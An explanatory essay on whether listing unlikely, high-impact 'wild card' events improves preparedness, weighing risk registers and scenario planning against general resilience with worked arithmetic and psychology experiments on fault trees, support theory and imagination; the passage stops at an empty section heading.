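# Does naming low-probability surprises in advance improve preparedness?

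## What naming a wild card means, and what counts as being prepared

In futures research, a wild card is an event that people judge unlikely but that would have very large effects. The usual example is a global pandemic, and another is a worldwide stock market collapse. Governments, companies and professional futurists keep lists of wild cards. They expect an organisation to cope better with an event it has named in advance. Critics doubt this. Some think that long lists go unread, others that repeated warnings tire their audience, and many would rather spend the money on general abilities that help in any emergency.

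The dispute has lasted partly because the events are rare, so there are few chances to compare organisations that named one with organisations that did not. People also use the terms loosely. "Naming" can mean adding a line to a spreadsheet or running a programme with a budget and staff, and people call an organisation "prepared" for reasons as different as having a well-informed director and coming through a flood unharmed.

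### Where the term comes from, and how far it stretches

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the US-based Institute for the Future brought the term "wild card" into futures research in 1992. Their joint study applied it to developments with a relatively low probability and a likely high impact. Hauptman, Hoppe and Raban note in *Wild cards in transport* (2015) that the study dealt mainly with business.

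John Petersen, an American futurist at the Arlington Institute, brought the idea to a wider public in his book *Out of the Blue* and defined it more strictly. According to *Wild Cards* (2001), KurzweilAI's adaptation of the book, a wild card must be global in scope, directly affect the human condition, be potentially disruptive (for good or ill), lie beyond the control of any single institution or person, and move too fast for social systems to respond effectively. Petersen excluded the entry of large numbers of women into the workforce in the 1950s, a surprise with great effects, because it happened slowly enough for society to adjust.

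Hardly anything meets that standard. Petersen thought the last such event to shake the world was probably the crash of 1929, with the depression that followed. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using The Future* (2025) is much less strict and lists nine examples since 1918, including the discovery of penicillin, the oil crises of the 1970s, the collapse of the Soviet Union and COVID-19. Its possible future examples include a computer virus that destroys all internet-connected data, a crop disease that causes global starvation and a breakthrough in fusion power.

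Other futurists doubt that much of what is on these lists belongs there. In a 2006 article in the Journal of Futures Studies, Elina Hiltunen reviewed the literature's examples and found that many were gradual changes. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, would reserve the term for events that strike suddenly, with few or no signs early enough to help planners, and he suspects that very few listed items would qualify. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 might not qualify, since the US government had considered the possibility beforehand.

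If a list of wild cards consists mostly of slow changes and events that specialists already expect, handling them well is little evidence that an organisation is prepared for surprises. The US Forest Service futurist David Bengston (2023), in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, therefore sorts wild cards by how easily people could foresee them. Those "in plain sight" are familiar to experts, as a pandemic was before 2020. Those "on the horizon" give few or no clear signals, but people who try hard to imagine them might succeed. Those "over the horizon" can't be detected by any method.

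Naming cannot directly help with that last class, which corresponds to what the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls black swans, events that nobody had thought of until they occurred. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018) accept in *Surprising Scenarios* that a surprise is no longer wholly unknown once someone has identified it, so the best a futurist can do is work with invented "proxies". A proxy is useful only if practice on an imagined event carries over to a different, real one, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

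Lists also appeal partly because the chance that something on a list will happen is much higher than the chance of any particular event on it. Suppose a list holds twenty independent events, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in a given year. The chance that at least one happens this year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, and over ten years it is about 87 per cent. The chance that a particular one happens within those ten years is just under 10 per cent. Advocates of naming tend to cite the chance that at least one event happens, while opponents tend to cite the chance of a particular event.

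### The claim and the charges against it

Petersen's first rule for wild cards is that thinking about them is valuable only if people do it before the event. He argued that the more people know about a possible event, the less threatening it becomes, "because the solutions become obvious". Early knowledge might let them defuse the event, or at least give them a head start in adjusting to it.

Hauptman and colleagues argue that major surprises often come from simple denial, which also leads people to overlook early signs. A vivid, unlikely scenario is supposed to break the habit of denial. Advocates also say that wild cards can be useful even if they never happen, because a company can test whether its strategy would survive several of them.

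Mendonça, Pina e Cunha and colleagues offer a more cautious version in *Wild Cards, Weak Signals and Organizational Improvisation* (2003), a working paper that the journal *Futures* published in 2004. In their system, naming wild cards is at most half of preparation. An organisation scans its surroundings for weak signals (small, ambiguous early signs of change) to catch the wild cards it can anticipate. It also develops the ability to improvise once a crisis is under way.

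List fatigue is the objection that people pay less attention to each item, or to the whole list, as the list grows or is repeated. Hauptman and colleagues note that the number of potential wild cards can be very large, and for practical reasons they asked their experts about only fourteen. A minister or a board has less patience than a survey team, and may give no thought to the fortieth catastrophe on a list.

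Crying wolf, also called the false-alarm effect, is when people respond more weakly to warnings because the events in earlier warnings never happened. Wild cards are especially prone to this, since even an honest warning about an event with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year will look wrong in most years. Bengston observes that public health experts had warned repeatedly of a pandemic, yet COVID-19 still thoroughly disrupted business as usual. This fits equally well with an audience that had tired of the warnings and one that had never paid attention to them.

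The remaining objection is that even if people read the list and believe it, the money would do more good elsewhere. Bengston concludes that general resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks that nobody foresaw, may be the only viable strategy for events over the horizon. Drawing on Brian Walker and David Salt's book *Resilience Thinking* (2006), he singles out three features of resilient systems: diversity, a modular structure in which one part can fail without bringing down the rest, and feedback tight enough that a disturbance in one place is quickly felt in others.

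Advocates have conceded much of this. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), a commentary on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, imagines solar flares that knock out satellites and quantum computers that break encryption. The stated goal is agility and recovery, explicitly not readiness for a specific event. So both camps want general ability, but they disagree about whether working through named events is a good way to build it or just makes people feel busy while budgets for practical measures such as generators are cut.

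### Five steps from naming to rehearsal

People use the word "preparing" for five different activities, and separating them clears up much of the confusion. One example is a hospital preparing for a week-long failure of the electricity grid.

- **Naming.** The risk committee identifies the week-long failure as a possibility and records it. Nobody need do anything further.
- **Assigning an owner.** The hospital makes one person, say the director of estates, answerable for the risk.
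- **Writing a plan.** The director's staff set down which wards close, who calls the fuel supplier and which patients move where.
- **Buying or training a capability.** The hospital installs generators, stores fuel and teaches nurses to ventilate patients by hand.
- **Rehearsing.** Staff practise, either in a table-top exercise, where officials talk their way through a simulated crisis, or in a live drill with the power off.

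Naming a wild card takes an afternoon. Generators cost money to buy and to maintain each year, and a live drill takes staff away from patients, so organisations do much more naming than rehearsing. The steps also need not happen in order. A hospital may have excellent generators because of ordinary storms, without anyone having imagined a week-long power cut. Critics of lists see that kind of hospital as the model to follow.

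People can name an event in advance without preparing for it. Bengston retells an example from 1940 that comes from the policy analyst Robert Lempert. Matthew Ridgway, later a famous American general, wrote a war-game scenario in which an enemy launched a surprise attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers refused to play it because they thought the attack too improbable to be a proper basis for an exercise. Japan attacked the fleet there in December 1941. Playing the game might not have saved any ships, since one exercise among army officers might not have changed the navy's routines, but writing the scenario without rehearsing it did nothing to prepare the fleet.

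Organisations can also name a possible event and then fail to act on it. In The Strategist's example, scenario planners had undoubtedly raised the possibility of a new land war in Europe before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, yet strategic reviews did not provide enough resources for the response. The commentary blames the decision-makers rather than the scenario. That is fair, but it is an odd defence of a tool meant to influence decision-makers. Bengston reports that the futurists Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall think identifying and monitoring even plainly visible wild cards is not enough to make leaders act, and that making the events believable is perhaps the biggest challenge.

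### Registers, worst cases and general plans

Governments and large firms usually name wild cards in a **risk register**, a maintained list of risks, each with scores for likelihood and impact and, normally, an owner. Many registers rate both on a scale of one to five and multiply the two ratings. A catastrophe with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact then scores five, the same as a trivial nuisance that happens every month. Some registers avoid this by plotting the two scores separately on a grid.

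A register entry such as "flooding" is too vague to plan from, because floods vary so much in size. Planners therefore write a **reasonable worst-case scenario**, the worst plausible version of the risk, and work out how many beds, boats or body bags it would require. The scenario is not a forecast, and most floods will be milder. Someone has to decide which versions are too far-fetched to count as reasonable, and a real event may fall outside the version they chose. This happened to British planners, who had prepared for pandemic influenza and then faced a coronavirus.

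A **hazard-specific plan** is preparation that is useful mainly for one named kind of event, such as a stock of antidote for one nerve agent. **All-hazards planning** starts from the functions that most emergencies share, such as warning the public, taking command, moving people out of danger and treating the injured. Planners prepare those functions once and then add short supplements for hazards with special demands, such as radiation.

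**Capability-based planning** moves further away from the list. An organisation decides what it must be able to do across many possible events and builds that, instead of planning for one expected event. The hospital might aim to run for four days without outside power and to receive a hundred casualties in an afternoon, whether the cause is a storm, a cyberattack or a war. In practice, planners still need to imagine some events to judge whether four days is the right number. The approach that critics of naming prefer therefore still involves some naming, which makes the two hard to compare cleanly.

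### What can be measured

Preparedness here means the ability to detect an event, respond to it and recover from it, judged by performance rather than by having a written plan. Because performance in a real catastrophe is hard to observe, researchers mostly rely on indirect measures.

| Measure | What a researcher collects | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether people have heard of the risk or can recall it | Whether they would act on it |
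| Judgement | Ratings of likelihood, impact or importance | Whether the ratings are right, and whether anyone uses them |
| Documents | Whether a plan exists, and how complete it is | Whether staff know it and can carry it out |
| Drill scores | Speed, errors and decisions in a simulated emergency | Whether the skill lasts and holds up in a real one |
| Outcomes | Deaths, losses and recovery time after a real event | How much of the result came from preparation |

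Most research on wild cards falls near the top of that table. The survey by Hauptman and colleagues, one of the larger ones, drew 281 experts in early 2014, 62 per cent of them academic researchers. Between 42 and 69 of them assessed each of the fourteen wild cards, which ranged from a total break in economic relations between the United States and the European Union to a collapse of freight transport as 3D printing spread. They rated how likely each event was in five periods, how vulnerable each branch of transport was, and how important it was for decision-makers to prepare. The survey is a careful record of expert judgement, but it could not show whether any port or railway became better prepared as a result. Its stated aim was only to enrich thinking about transport scenarios.

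Other studies count what the documents contain or what workshop participants can think of. Bengston describes a review of 22 scenario studies, half of which dealt with an abrupt or gradual break in trend. He also describes his own exercise, in which participants identified more than 200 possible consequences of abrupt climate change, a count that measures their imagination.

Much of the literature reports no measurements. Silva's master's thesis, *Wild Cards* (2013), found 71 relevant articles, of which 65 per cent were theoretical. About 70 per cent addressed other researchers rather than businesses or governments.

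Outcomes matter most but are the hardest measure to interpret. The events are few and differ from one another, and rich, well-run places tend to have better plans and also to fare better for other reasons. Successful prevention also removes the evidence that it was needed, which is often called the prevention paradox, although Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase for something else. Drill scores are a compromise. A researcher can assign some teams to prepare for a named emergency and others to train generally, then compare them in the same simulated crisis, which isn't possible in a real disaster. A team may do well in the emergency it rehearsed and badly in one that nobody listed, so a fair trial has to include both.

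## Why naming might help, and when general preparation should win

Theory can help identify what a trial of naming would have to measure, but it can't settle whether naming works. Advocates argue that working through a specific event reveals missing capabilities and helps people recognize similar events sooner, and that a few scenarios can represent a much larger class of events. Opponents reply that the event that causes the damage is usually not on the list, so the money should go toward withstanding shocks of any kind.

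### Exposing capabilities nobody has bought

Some capabilities take years to build, so an organisation can't wait until it needs them to start. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence think tank, gives the example of language skills in 1941. Even after Pearl Harbor had made the Japanese threat obvious, the United States lacked the intelligence staff to meet it. Recruiters struggled to find Japanese linguists, partly because officials were suspicious of Americans of Japanese origin.

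Advocates reason that someone who had worked through a war with Japan in advance would have asked who was going to read the intercepts. Such an exercise helps only if the organisation lacks something it will need and nobody has noticed. Working through a particular event must then reveal the gap, and someone with a budget must fill it. The gap must also be one that nobody could fill in time once the event had begun. Pearl Harbor is an awkward example for advocates, because the US Navy had been planning for a war with Japan for decades, under the name War Plan Orange, and still lacked the linguists it needed.

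James Dewar, a RAND mathematician who also wrote about wild card scenarios for the US National Intelligence Council, developed a procedure for finding gaps. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, he explains that planners start with an existing plan and look for the assumptions that are both most important to its success and most uncertain. The Lateral Lens' practitioner's guide, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, advises taking only two or three of them forward. Planners then ask what changes in the world could make an assumption fail within the life of the plan, a limit they need because every assumption fails eventually.

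A hospital preparing for a week without grid power might have a plan that assumes fuel lorries will arrive on the third day. Planners can test that assumption by imagining a flood that closes the roads or an epidemic among the drivers. They are using these wild cards to find weaknesses in the plan, so the probability of each hardly matters. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) similarly treats scenarios as concise summaries of where a proposed policy is vulnerable.

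Without inventing a flood, the planners could have asked what happens if no fuel comes, which is how capability-based planning works. Advocates of naming surprises therefore have to claim that people dismiss the bare question (by answering "we have a contract", for example) more easily than they dismiss a story. Experiments can test this psychological claim.

Budgets are a separate difficulty. The Strategist acknowledges that long-term protection often loses out to near-term priorities, and that resilience takes preparation as well as thinking. It suggests asking what an organisation would regret not having done, and treating any choice that makes sense across several wild cards as probably worth making anyway. A fuel store that would help in five scenarios is a general capability, even if planners identified the need for it by naming five events.

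### Recognising the event sooner

Responses to a crisis often start late because people take time to accept what is happening. The same institute notes that the United States did not formally define the Soviet Union as its main threat until April 1950, in the policy paper NSC-68, almost five years after the Second World War ended.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives one reason why naming might shorten such delays. Suppose an analyst receives one report a week, and each report is ten times as likely if a certain catastrophe has begun as it would be otherwise. If she starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, she needs four reports to reach even odds. A colleague who has already thought through the event and starts at 1 in 100 needs only two, and so gets there two weeks sooner. Someone who has never considered the event has no probability to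 revise, and will probably interpret the reports as signs of something familiar.

If misleading reports of this kind turn up by chance one week in ten, two in a row have a 1 in 100 chance and four in a row a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the colleague who is a fortnight quicker raises false alarms about a hundred times as often. Naming improves recognition only if it moves people's estimates closer to the truth, and a vivid scenario can just as easily make them too high. A run of quiet years should also lower the estimate a little.

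Naming a threat may also lead people to mistake a different threat for it. Staff who have rehearsed for influenza may take longer to realise that a coronavirus is not influenza than staff who haven't rehearsed for any particular disease, because they already have an explanation in mind.

The argument for naming also has an institutional version that doesn't depend on anyone's private estimates. A declassified CIA paper describes barriers to early recognition within intelligence agencies, including poor sharing of information and pressure for consensus and "clean story lines", which tends to limit discussion of unlikely outcomes. In such an agency, a junior analyst can more easily raise a possibility that is already on an official list. But the people who compile the list work under the same pressure. The officers who refused to play Ridgway's Pearl Harbor game kept the event out of the exercise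 because they thought it too improbable, though its improbability was what would have made the exercise useful.

### Letting one scenario stand for a class

A hospital can't plan for every cause of a week-long power failure, and it doesn't need to. A solar storm, a cyberattack, an ice storm and a strike at the power stations would all cut off its electricity, so planning for one covers much of what the others would require. In effect, the planner samples one event from a class to prepare for the rest.

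The probability that matters is therefore the chance of the failure from any cause. Suppose eight independent causes each have a 1 per cent chance a year of producing it. The solar storm she wrote about will probably not happen in her career, but the chance that at least one of the eight does is 7.7 per cent a year. A critic who dismisses the plan because the storm is unlikely has used the wrong number. But the higher figure applies only to the parts of the plan that work whatever the cause, such as fuel and hand ventilation, and not to a satellite-failure procedure she wrote for the storm.

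Sampling scenarios can also introduce bias, as it can in polling, because people who draw up lists tend to choose events they can picture. Ten scenarios in which the staff stay healthy and the phones keep working are much the same test repeated ten times.

In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues trace the bias to the way people use the word "plausible". They start from a 1981 proposal by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick that every risk assessment should include a category called "other" for scenarios nobody has thought of. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the category is honest, but object that admitting ignorance doesn't stop anyone from being surprised. They argue that one purpose of a risk assessment must be to move as many possibilities as it can out of "other" and onto the list of things people explicitly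 consider.

The most common method of scenario planning, known as Intuitive Logics, is meant to help people think beyond past experience. Participants choose an issue, list the forces that drive it, and join them into diagrams of cause and effect. They then push each diagram to its two most extreme but still plausible outcomes, and build scenarios from the combinations. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that people judge plausibility by how well something fits what has already happened, so the method brings past experience back in when participants choose the extremes. Because people judge surprise by contrast with experience, the remedy is to ask for surprising outcomes instead of plausible ones.

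They tested the change on 264 adults with degrees, recruited online. Each saw diagrams for COVID-19 deaths in England and for UK house prices, with a recent figure for each, and gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. Some were asked for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "probable" ones. For house prices, with the simpler diagram, the average gap between high and low was about £174,000 under "surprising", £100,000 under "plausible" and £66,000 under "probable". The COVID-19 estimates also spread further under "surprising", but that result is weaker because a few enormous guesses probably pulled up the average, and the difference from "plausible" is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

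This is decent evidence that the wording of a prompt limits what people put forward, but it doesn't show that anyone became better prepared, or even that the wider estimates were more accurate. Some participants may have given a bigger number just because the word seemed to call for one. The finding is still relevant to risk registers, because a reasonable worst-case scenario also depends on the word "plausible", so planners may be working with something closer to a probable case than they realise.

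Computer simulation is another way to draw a less biased sample. Bengston reports that Lempert, Popper and Bankes used it to generate large groups of plausible scenarios for long-term sustainability planning, far more than a workshop could write. He also reports a caution from Ilmola and Rovenskaya, whose simulations of extreme shocks produced surprises such as the total collapse of regional economies. The surprises a model can produce still depend on the data and rules of behaviour its builders put in.

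### Taleb's case for robustness over prediction

Taleb, a former derivatives trader, thinks the effort to draw a better sample is misplaced. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) limits his claim by sorting decisions in two ways. In some decisions, such as a bet on a football match, it matters only whether an event happens, while in others its size matters too. In some domains extremes barely affect the total, and in others they dominate it. Adding the heaviest person on Earth to a group of a thousand would hardly change their combined weight, but adding Bill Gates would transform their combined wealth. Taleb thinks statistics work well enough except when size matters *and* extremes dominate. Most wild cards fall into this category, the "fourth quadrant" of his title.

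Part of Taleb's argument about that quadrant concerns data. He reckons that estimating how often an event happens takes roughly three times as much history as the average gap between occurrences. That means some 3,000 days for an event that happens every 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens every 5,000. By the same ratio, estimating the frequency of a once-a-century wild card takes about 300 years of comparable records. Hardly any ministry or company has them, so the "1 per cent a year" in a register is mostly theory or guesswork.

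Predicting the size of an event is harder still. Among stock market losses worse than 5 of Taleb's units, the average is about 8, but among those worse than 100, the average is 250. The average loss lies further beyond the threshold as the threshold rises, so there is no typical disaster to plan for. Taleb points out that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude. A planner who writes "major war" on a list may correctly predict the event but offer no useful guidance about its consequences.

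Planners can't rely on history either. Taleb analysed more than 20 million data points on economic variables over forty years and concluded that past extreme losses do not predict later ones. In one derivatives portfolio, close to 99 per cent of the variation over two decades came from the day the European Monetary System collapsed. He therefore dismisses scenario analysis and stress testing, which usually rely on the past or on a theory that seems sensible. He adds that people take more risk when given such numbers, even if they know the numbers are unreliable. If so, a scored register would be worse than no register.

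He recommends redundancy, meaning spare cash, spare capacity, and limits on how much an organisation can lose. He compares redundancy to a financial option. The holder pays for it every year and usually gets nothing back, but may need it to survive.

Taleb and Derbyshire's group largely agree that the problem is people building their scenarios out of the past. Derbyshire and colleagues would have people imagine more widely, while Taleb would have them depend less on imagining correctly. But Taleb's objections apply mainly to probabilities and forecasts of size, which a planner doesn't need when using a scenario only to find out whether the fuel lorries are a weak point.

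Advocates of naming can also reasonably argue that redundancy itself requires some naming. Most of Taleb's evidence comes from finance, where a bank's capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it. Few other buffers are so flexible. A hospital, for example, needs spare generators for a blackout but spare masks for a virus, and it is hard to see how its managers could decide what to hold without picturing some events. They must also decide how much to hold, which requires some answer to the kind of question Taleb raises about Goldman Sachs. On one day in August 2007 the bank had 24 times its average volume of transactions, and he asks whether 29 times would have broken the system.

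Taleb also calls the physicist Albert-László Barabási's warning of a New York blackout like that of August 2003 "quite prophetic", and complains that the energy supply has only become more efficient since then, with less slack. If he is right, preparation failed because nobody funded spare capacity, even though Barabási had named the event.

How often the damaging event is missing from the list has to be learned from past events, not theory. But it is easy to work out how much that frequency matters to the choice between naming surprises and general preparation.

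### The arithmetic of a long list

Suppose a list of independent wild cards, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, grows from twenty to fifty. The chance that any particular one happens within ten years stays at 9.6 per cent, but the chance that at least one does rises from 87 per cent to 99.3 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

The 99.3 per cent figure may be an argument for planning, but it gives little support to planning item by item. Suppose the organisation can make specific plans for only ten of the fifty events and has no idea which are most likely. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of those ten happens in the decade, so the plans may well prove useful. There is also a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the other forty happens, and the odds are four to one that the first event to happen will have no plan.

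The 99.3 per cent figure depends on two questionable assumptions, one of which is that the events are independent. If a single cause, such as a large war, tended to bring on many of the listed events together, the average number of events would stay the same, but they would come in clusters with quiet decades between. If all fifty always struck together, the ten-year chance of at least one would fall to 9.6 per cent.

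The other assumption is that each event has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. Fifty such events would produce about five a decade, more than history shows at a global scale. The Copenhagen Institute's nine examples since 1918 come to about one every twelve years, and hardly any events meet Petersen's stricter standard. If nine were a full count, the chance of at least one in a decade would be nearer 57 per cent, and the average item on a list of fifty would have a yearly chance of about 0.17 per cent. The nine are only examples, so the true rate is higher, though we don't know by how much, and Bengston cites research finding that people consistently underestimate how often wild cards occur. A hospital or company can also suffer a local catastrophe that world histories don't record. Even so, a planner who gives every entry on a long list a 1 per cent chance should check how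 many disasters that implies.

### Where a fixed budget does most good

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice between specific and general preparation depends on. An organisation faces N scenarios, each of which has a 1 per cent chance a year and would cause a loss of 100. Its budget will buy either ten specific plans, each of which cuts the loss from its own scenario by 60, or one general capability that cuts the loss from every scenario by 25.

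The ten plans save 10 × 0.01 × 60 = 6 a year on average, however long the list is. With N scenarios on the list, the general capability saves N × 0.01 × 25 = 0.25N. The two are equal at 24 scenarios, and the general capability saves more on any longer list. With fifty scenarios it saves 12.5 a year, about twice as much as the ten plans.

Ranking the scenarios by likelihood can reverse this result. Suppose that ten of the fifty have a 5 per cent chance a year, the other forty have a 1 per cent chance, and planners can pick out the ten. Specific plans for those ten save 10 × 0.05 × 60 = 30 a year, while the general capability saves (10 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.01) × 25 = 22.5.

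| Case (illustrative) | Ten specific plans save, per year | General capability saves, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, all at 1% | 6 | 2.5 |
| 24 scenarios, all at 1% | 6 | 6 |
| 50 scenarios, all at 1% | 6 | 12.5 |
| 50 scenarios, ten at 5%, planners pick all ten | 30 | 22.5 |
| 50 scenarios, ten at 5%, planners pick five of the ten | 18 | 22.5 |
| 50 scenarios, ten at 5%, planners pick all ten, plus 50 unlisted at 1% | 30 | 35 |

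Specific plans do better than the general capability only if planners can use the ranking to pick at least seven of the ten likely scenarios correctly. They lose 2.4 a year for each one they miss. The likely scenarios must also be sufficiently more probable than the rest. If their chance were 2 per cent a year instead of 5, the general capability would do better even with perfect selection, because the break-even point is just under 3 per cent.

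Taleb's premise concerns events nobody listed. Suppose these also cause a loss of 100, and that specific plans do nothing for them while the general capability still reduces the loss by 25. With perfect ranking, the general capability then prevents more loss on average than the specific plans if more than a quarter of the events that strike are unlisted. So, at least on these numbers, opponents of naming can be right even if most damaging events were listed.

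Advocates can point to spillover, the help that a plan for one event gives with others. In the earlier example of fifty scenarios at 1 per cent each, the ten specific plans reduce expected loss by 6, compared with 12.5 for general preparation. The two options would be equal if the ten plans together also reduced the loss from each of the forty unplanned scenarios by a little over 16. Whether real plans spill over that much has to be measured, and comparisons between hazards offer some evidence.

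The choice therefore depends on how long the list is, how well anyone can rank it, and how much a plan for one event helps with others. In Bengston's terms, wild cards in plain sight can be ranked to some extent, so specific plans might work for them, but there is nothing to rank for events over the horizon.

### Adding a specific plan to a general base

Few organisations have to choose one or the other outright. The practical question is usually whether to add a particular plan once some general capability is in place. The plan is worth adding if its yearly saving exceeds its yearly cost, where

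saving = (chance of the event × extra loss avoided) + savings on other events.

A specific plan should be credited only with the loss it prevents beyond what the general base would have prevented anyway. In the example, the base has already reduced the loss from 100 to 75. Suppose a specific plan costs 1 a year and would remove 60 per cent of the remaining loss, or 45. It is worth buying if the event's yearly chance is above 1 in 45, or about 2.2 per cent. If the plan overlaps so much with the base that it removes only another 20, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. If the plan instead also took 5 off the loss from each of the other forty-nine scenarios, it would save 2.45 a year on those alone. It would then be worth buying whatever the chance of its own event, but it would hardly be a specific plan any more.

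The plan must also save more than the same money would if spent on general capability. Suppose spending another 1 a year on general capability would cut the loss from each of the fifty scenarios by a further 4, saving an average of 2 a year. The specific plan that removes 45 must then save more than 2 a year, which requires a yearly chance above 4.4 per cent. But additions to general capability normally bring smaller and smaller gains, as when a third generator helps less than the first. As those gains shrink, more of the specific plans become worth funding.

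Writing a plan in advance adds little if staff could put it together in the first days of an event. The strongest candidates for specific preparation are things that general preparation can't replace and that nobody can get quickly, such as an antidote that takes months to manufacture or a corps of trained linguists.

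## Experiments on imagining and listing unlikely events

Specific plans help only when planners can judge which scenarios are likelier. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how listing an event, or asking people to imagine it, changes their judgement of it. Most participants were students who read a short description and gave a numerical judgement. None faced a real emergency, so the experiments can show whether naming an event makes people take it more seriously, but not whether they would then handle it better.

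### Causes missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show what could make a system fail. The failure sits at the top, each type of cause has its own branch, and a last branch usually covers "all other problems". In the best-known experiment on lists, reported in *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew such a tree for a car that will not start and asked participants to estimate what share of starting failures belonged on each branch.

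One group saw the full tree, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism. They put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw the same tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches 39 per cent, so the second group should have raised "all other problems" to about 47 per cent, but they raised it only to 14. Most of the missing 39 points went to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. A third group, whose tree lacked the other three branches, put 23 per cent under "all other problems", when the first group's estimates implied 61.

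Experience in a field does not seem to stop people from underestimating causes left off a list. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 experiment in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo gave hospitality managers a fault tree with six of the twelve causes removed from one branch. If the managers had known all the major causes and kept them in mind, the full probability of the missing six would have moved to the "all other" category, but very little of it did.

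The participants may have trusted the diagram rather than forgotten the missing causes. Someone who sees a professional-looking diagram may reasonably assume that it covers the main causes and that anything left out is minor. The difference hardly matters for a risk register, since readers of an official list have even more reason to trust it. This interpretation supports the complaint by Derbyshire and colleagues that a category called "other" does little to prevent surprise.

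An error of this size could easily change what a committee funds. In the earlier invented example, general capability did better than even perfectly chosen specific plans once more than a quarter of the events that struck were unlisted. A committee that made the second group's error would put the unlisted share at 14 per cent when its own beliefs implied 47, and so would fund the specific plans. But the experiment was about cars, which are much more familiar than national catastrophes, and nobody knows whether a committee's error would be larger or smaller.

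### How splitting an event makes it seem likelier

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. By analogy, the number of entries a hazard gets in a risk register may matter more than how detailed each entry is.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, whose strength they call its support. When people weigh a hypothesis H against an alternative A,

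judged probability of H = support for H ÷ (support for H + support for A).

A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind. Breaking a hypothesis into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, therefore tends to raise its judged probability. Unpacking the alternative tends to lower the hypothesis's judged probability. Suppose a hospital manager is judging whether the power will fail for a week at some point in the next ten years. The support values below are invented.

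| How someone puts the question | Support for a failure | Support for no failure | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A week-long power failure" | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| "A week-long power failure caused by an ice storm, a cyberattack, a strike or anything else" | 5 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 14 | 90 | 13.5% |
| "A week-long power failure, as against ten years in which spare lines, repair crews or good luck prevent one" | 10 | 120 | 7.7% |

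The three rows differ only in the wording of the question. The event and what the manager knows about the grid are the same in each.

The effect in real data can be larger. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford undergraduates how likely it was that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes, and their average answer was 58 per cent. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent.

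One objection is that participants take the wording as a hint, assuming the researcher mentioned cancer because it matters. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit couldn't be a hint about family size, but the estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect was also stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, so it may be smaller in a register where people estimate how many years out of a thousand an event would happen in, rather than its probability.

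Unpacking an event into parts usually inflates its judged probability, but not always. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the judged probabilities of the parts sometimes added up to more than that of the whole and sometimes to less. It also cites earlier work in which the probabilities of two complementary possibilities added up to less than 1, which the original theory rules out. The usual inflation might well fail to occur for wild cards that bring little evidence to mind.

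Taken with the fault-tree results, this means that people take the events on a list more seriously and pay less attention to events missing from it. Advocates hope for the first effect, and if people tend to underestimate wild cards, as Bengston's sources suggest, some increase in concern is welcome. But the increase depends on how the compilers arranged the list. If they give cyberattacks five lines and pandemics one, readers will probably think cyberattacks are more important, even if the evidence on the two hazards is equally strong. Planners who have to rank the hazards could then rank them wrongly.

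### Imagining that it happens

Advocates of wild cards usually want something more vivid than a register. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether merely imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates each imagined one of the two candidates winning. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

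Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, and supposed that explaining it made it seem more likely by supplying causes. Carroll thought the availability heuristic explained the effect more simply. Under this heuristic, people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, and an event they have just imagined comes to mind easily.

Vivid scenarios rely on this mechanism, which works whether or not the scenario is realistic. Each group in Carroll's experiment came to see the outcome it had pictured as more likely, and they can't both have become more accurate. An election with two well-known candidates is easy to imagine, but a wild card may be so strange that people struggle to picture it. The same mechanism could then make it seem less likely after they try.

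Imagining an event can affect what people do as well as what they expect. Gregory and colleagues (1982) had some homeowners imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and those homeowners were later more likely to subscribe when a salesperson came to the door. This is encouraging for advocates of naming surprises in advance, because most experiments measure only how likely people think an event is. But preparing for a week without electricity is more expensive and less pleasant than subscribing to cable television, and usually no salesperson prompts people to do it.

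### Looking back on a failure that hasn't happened

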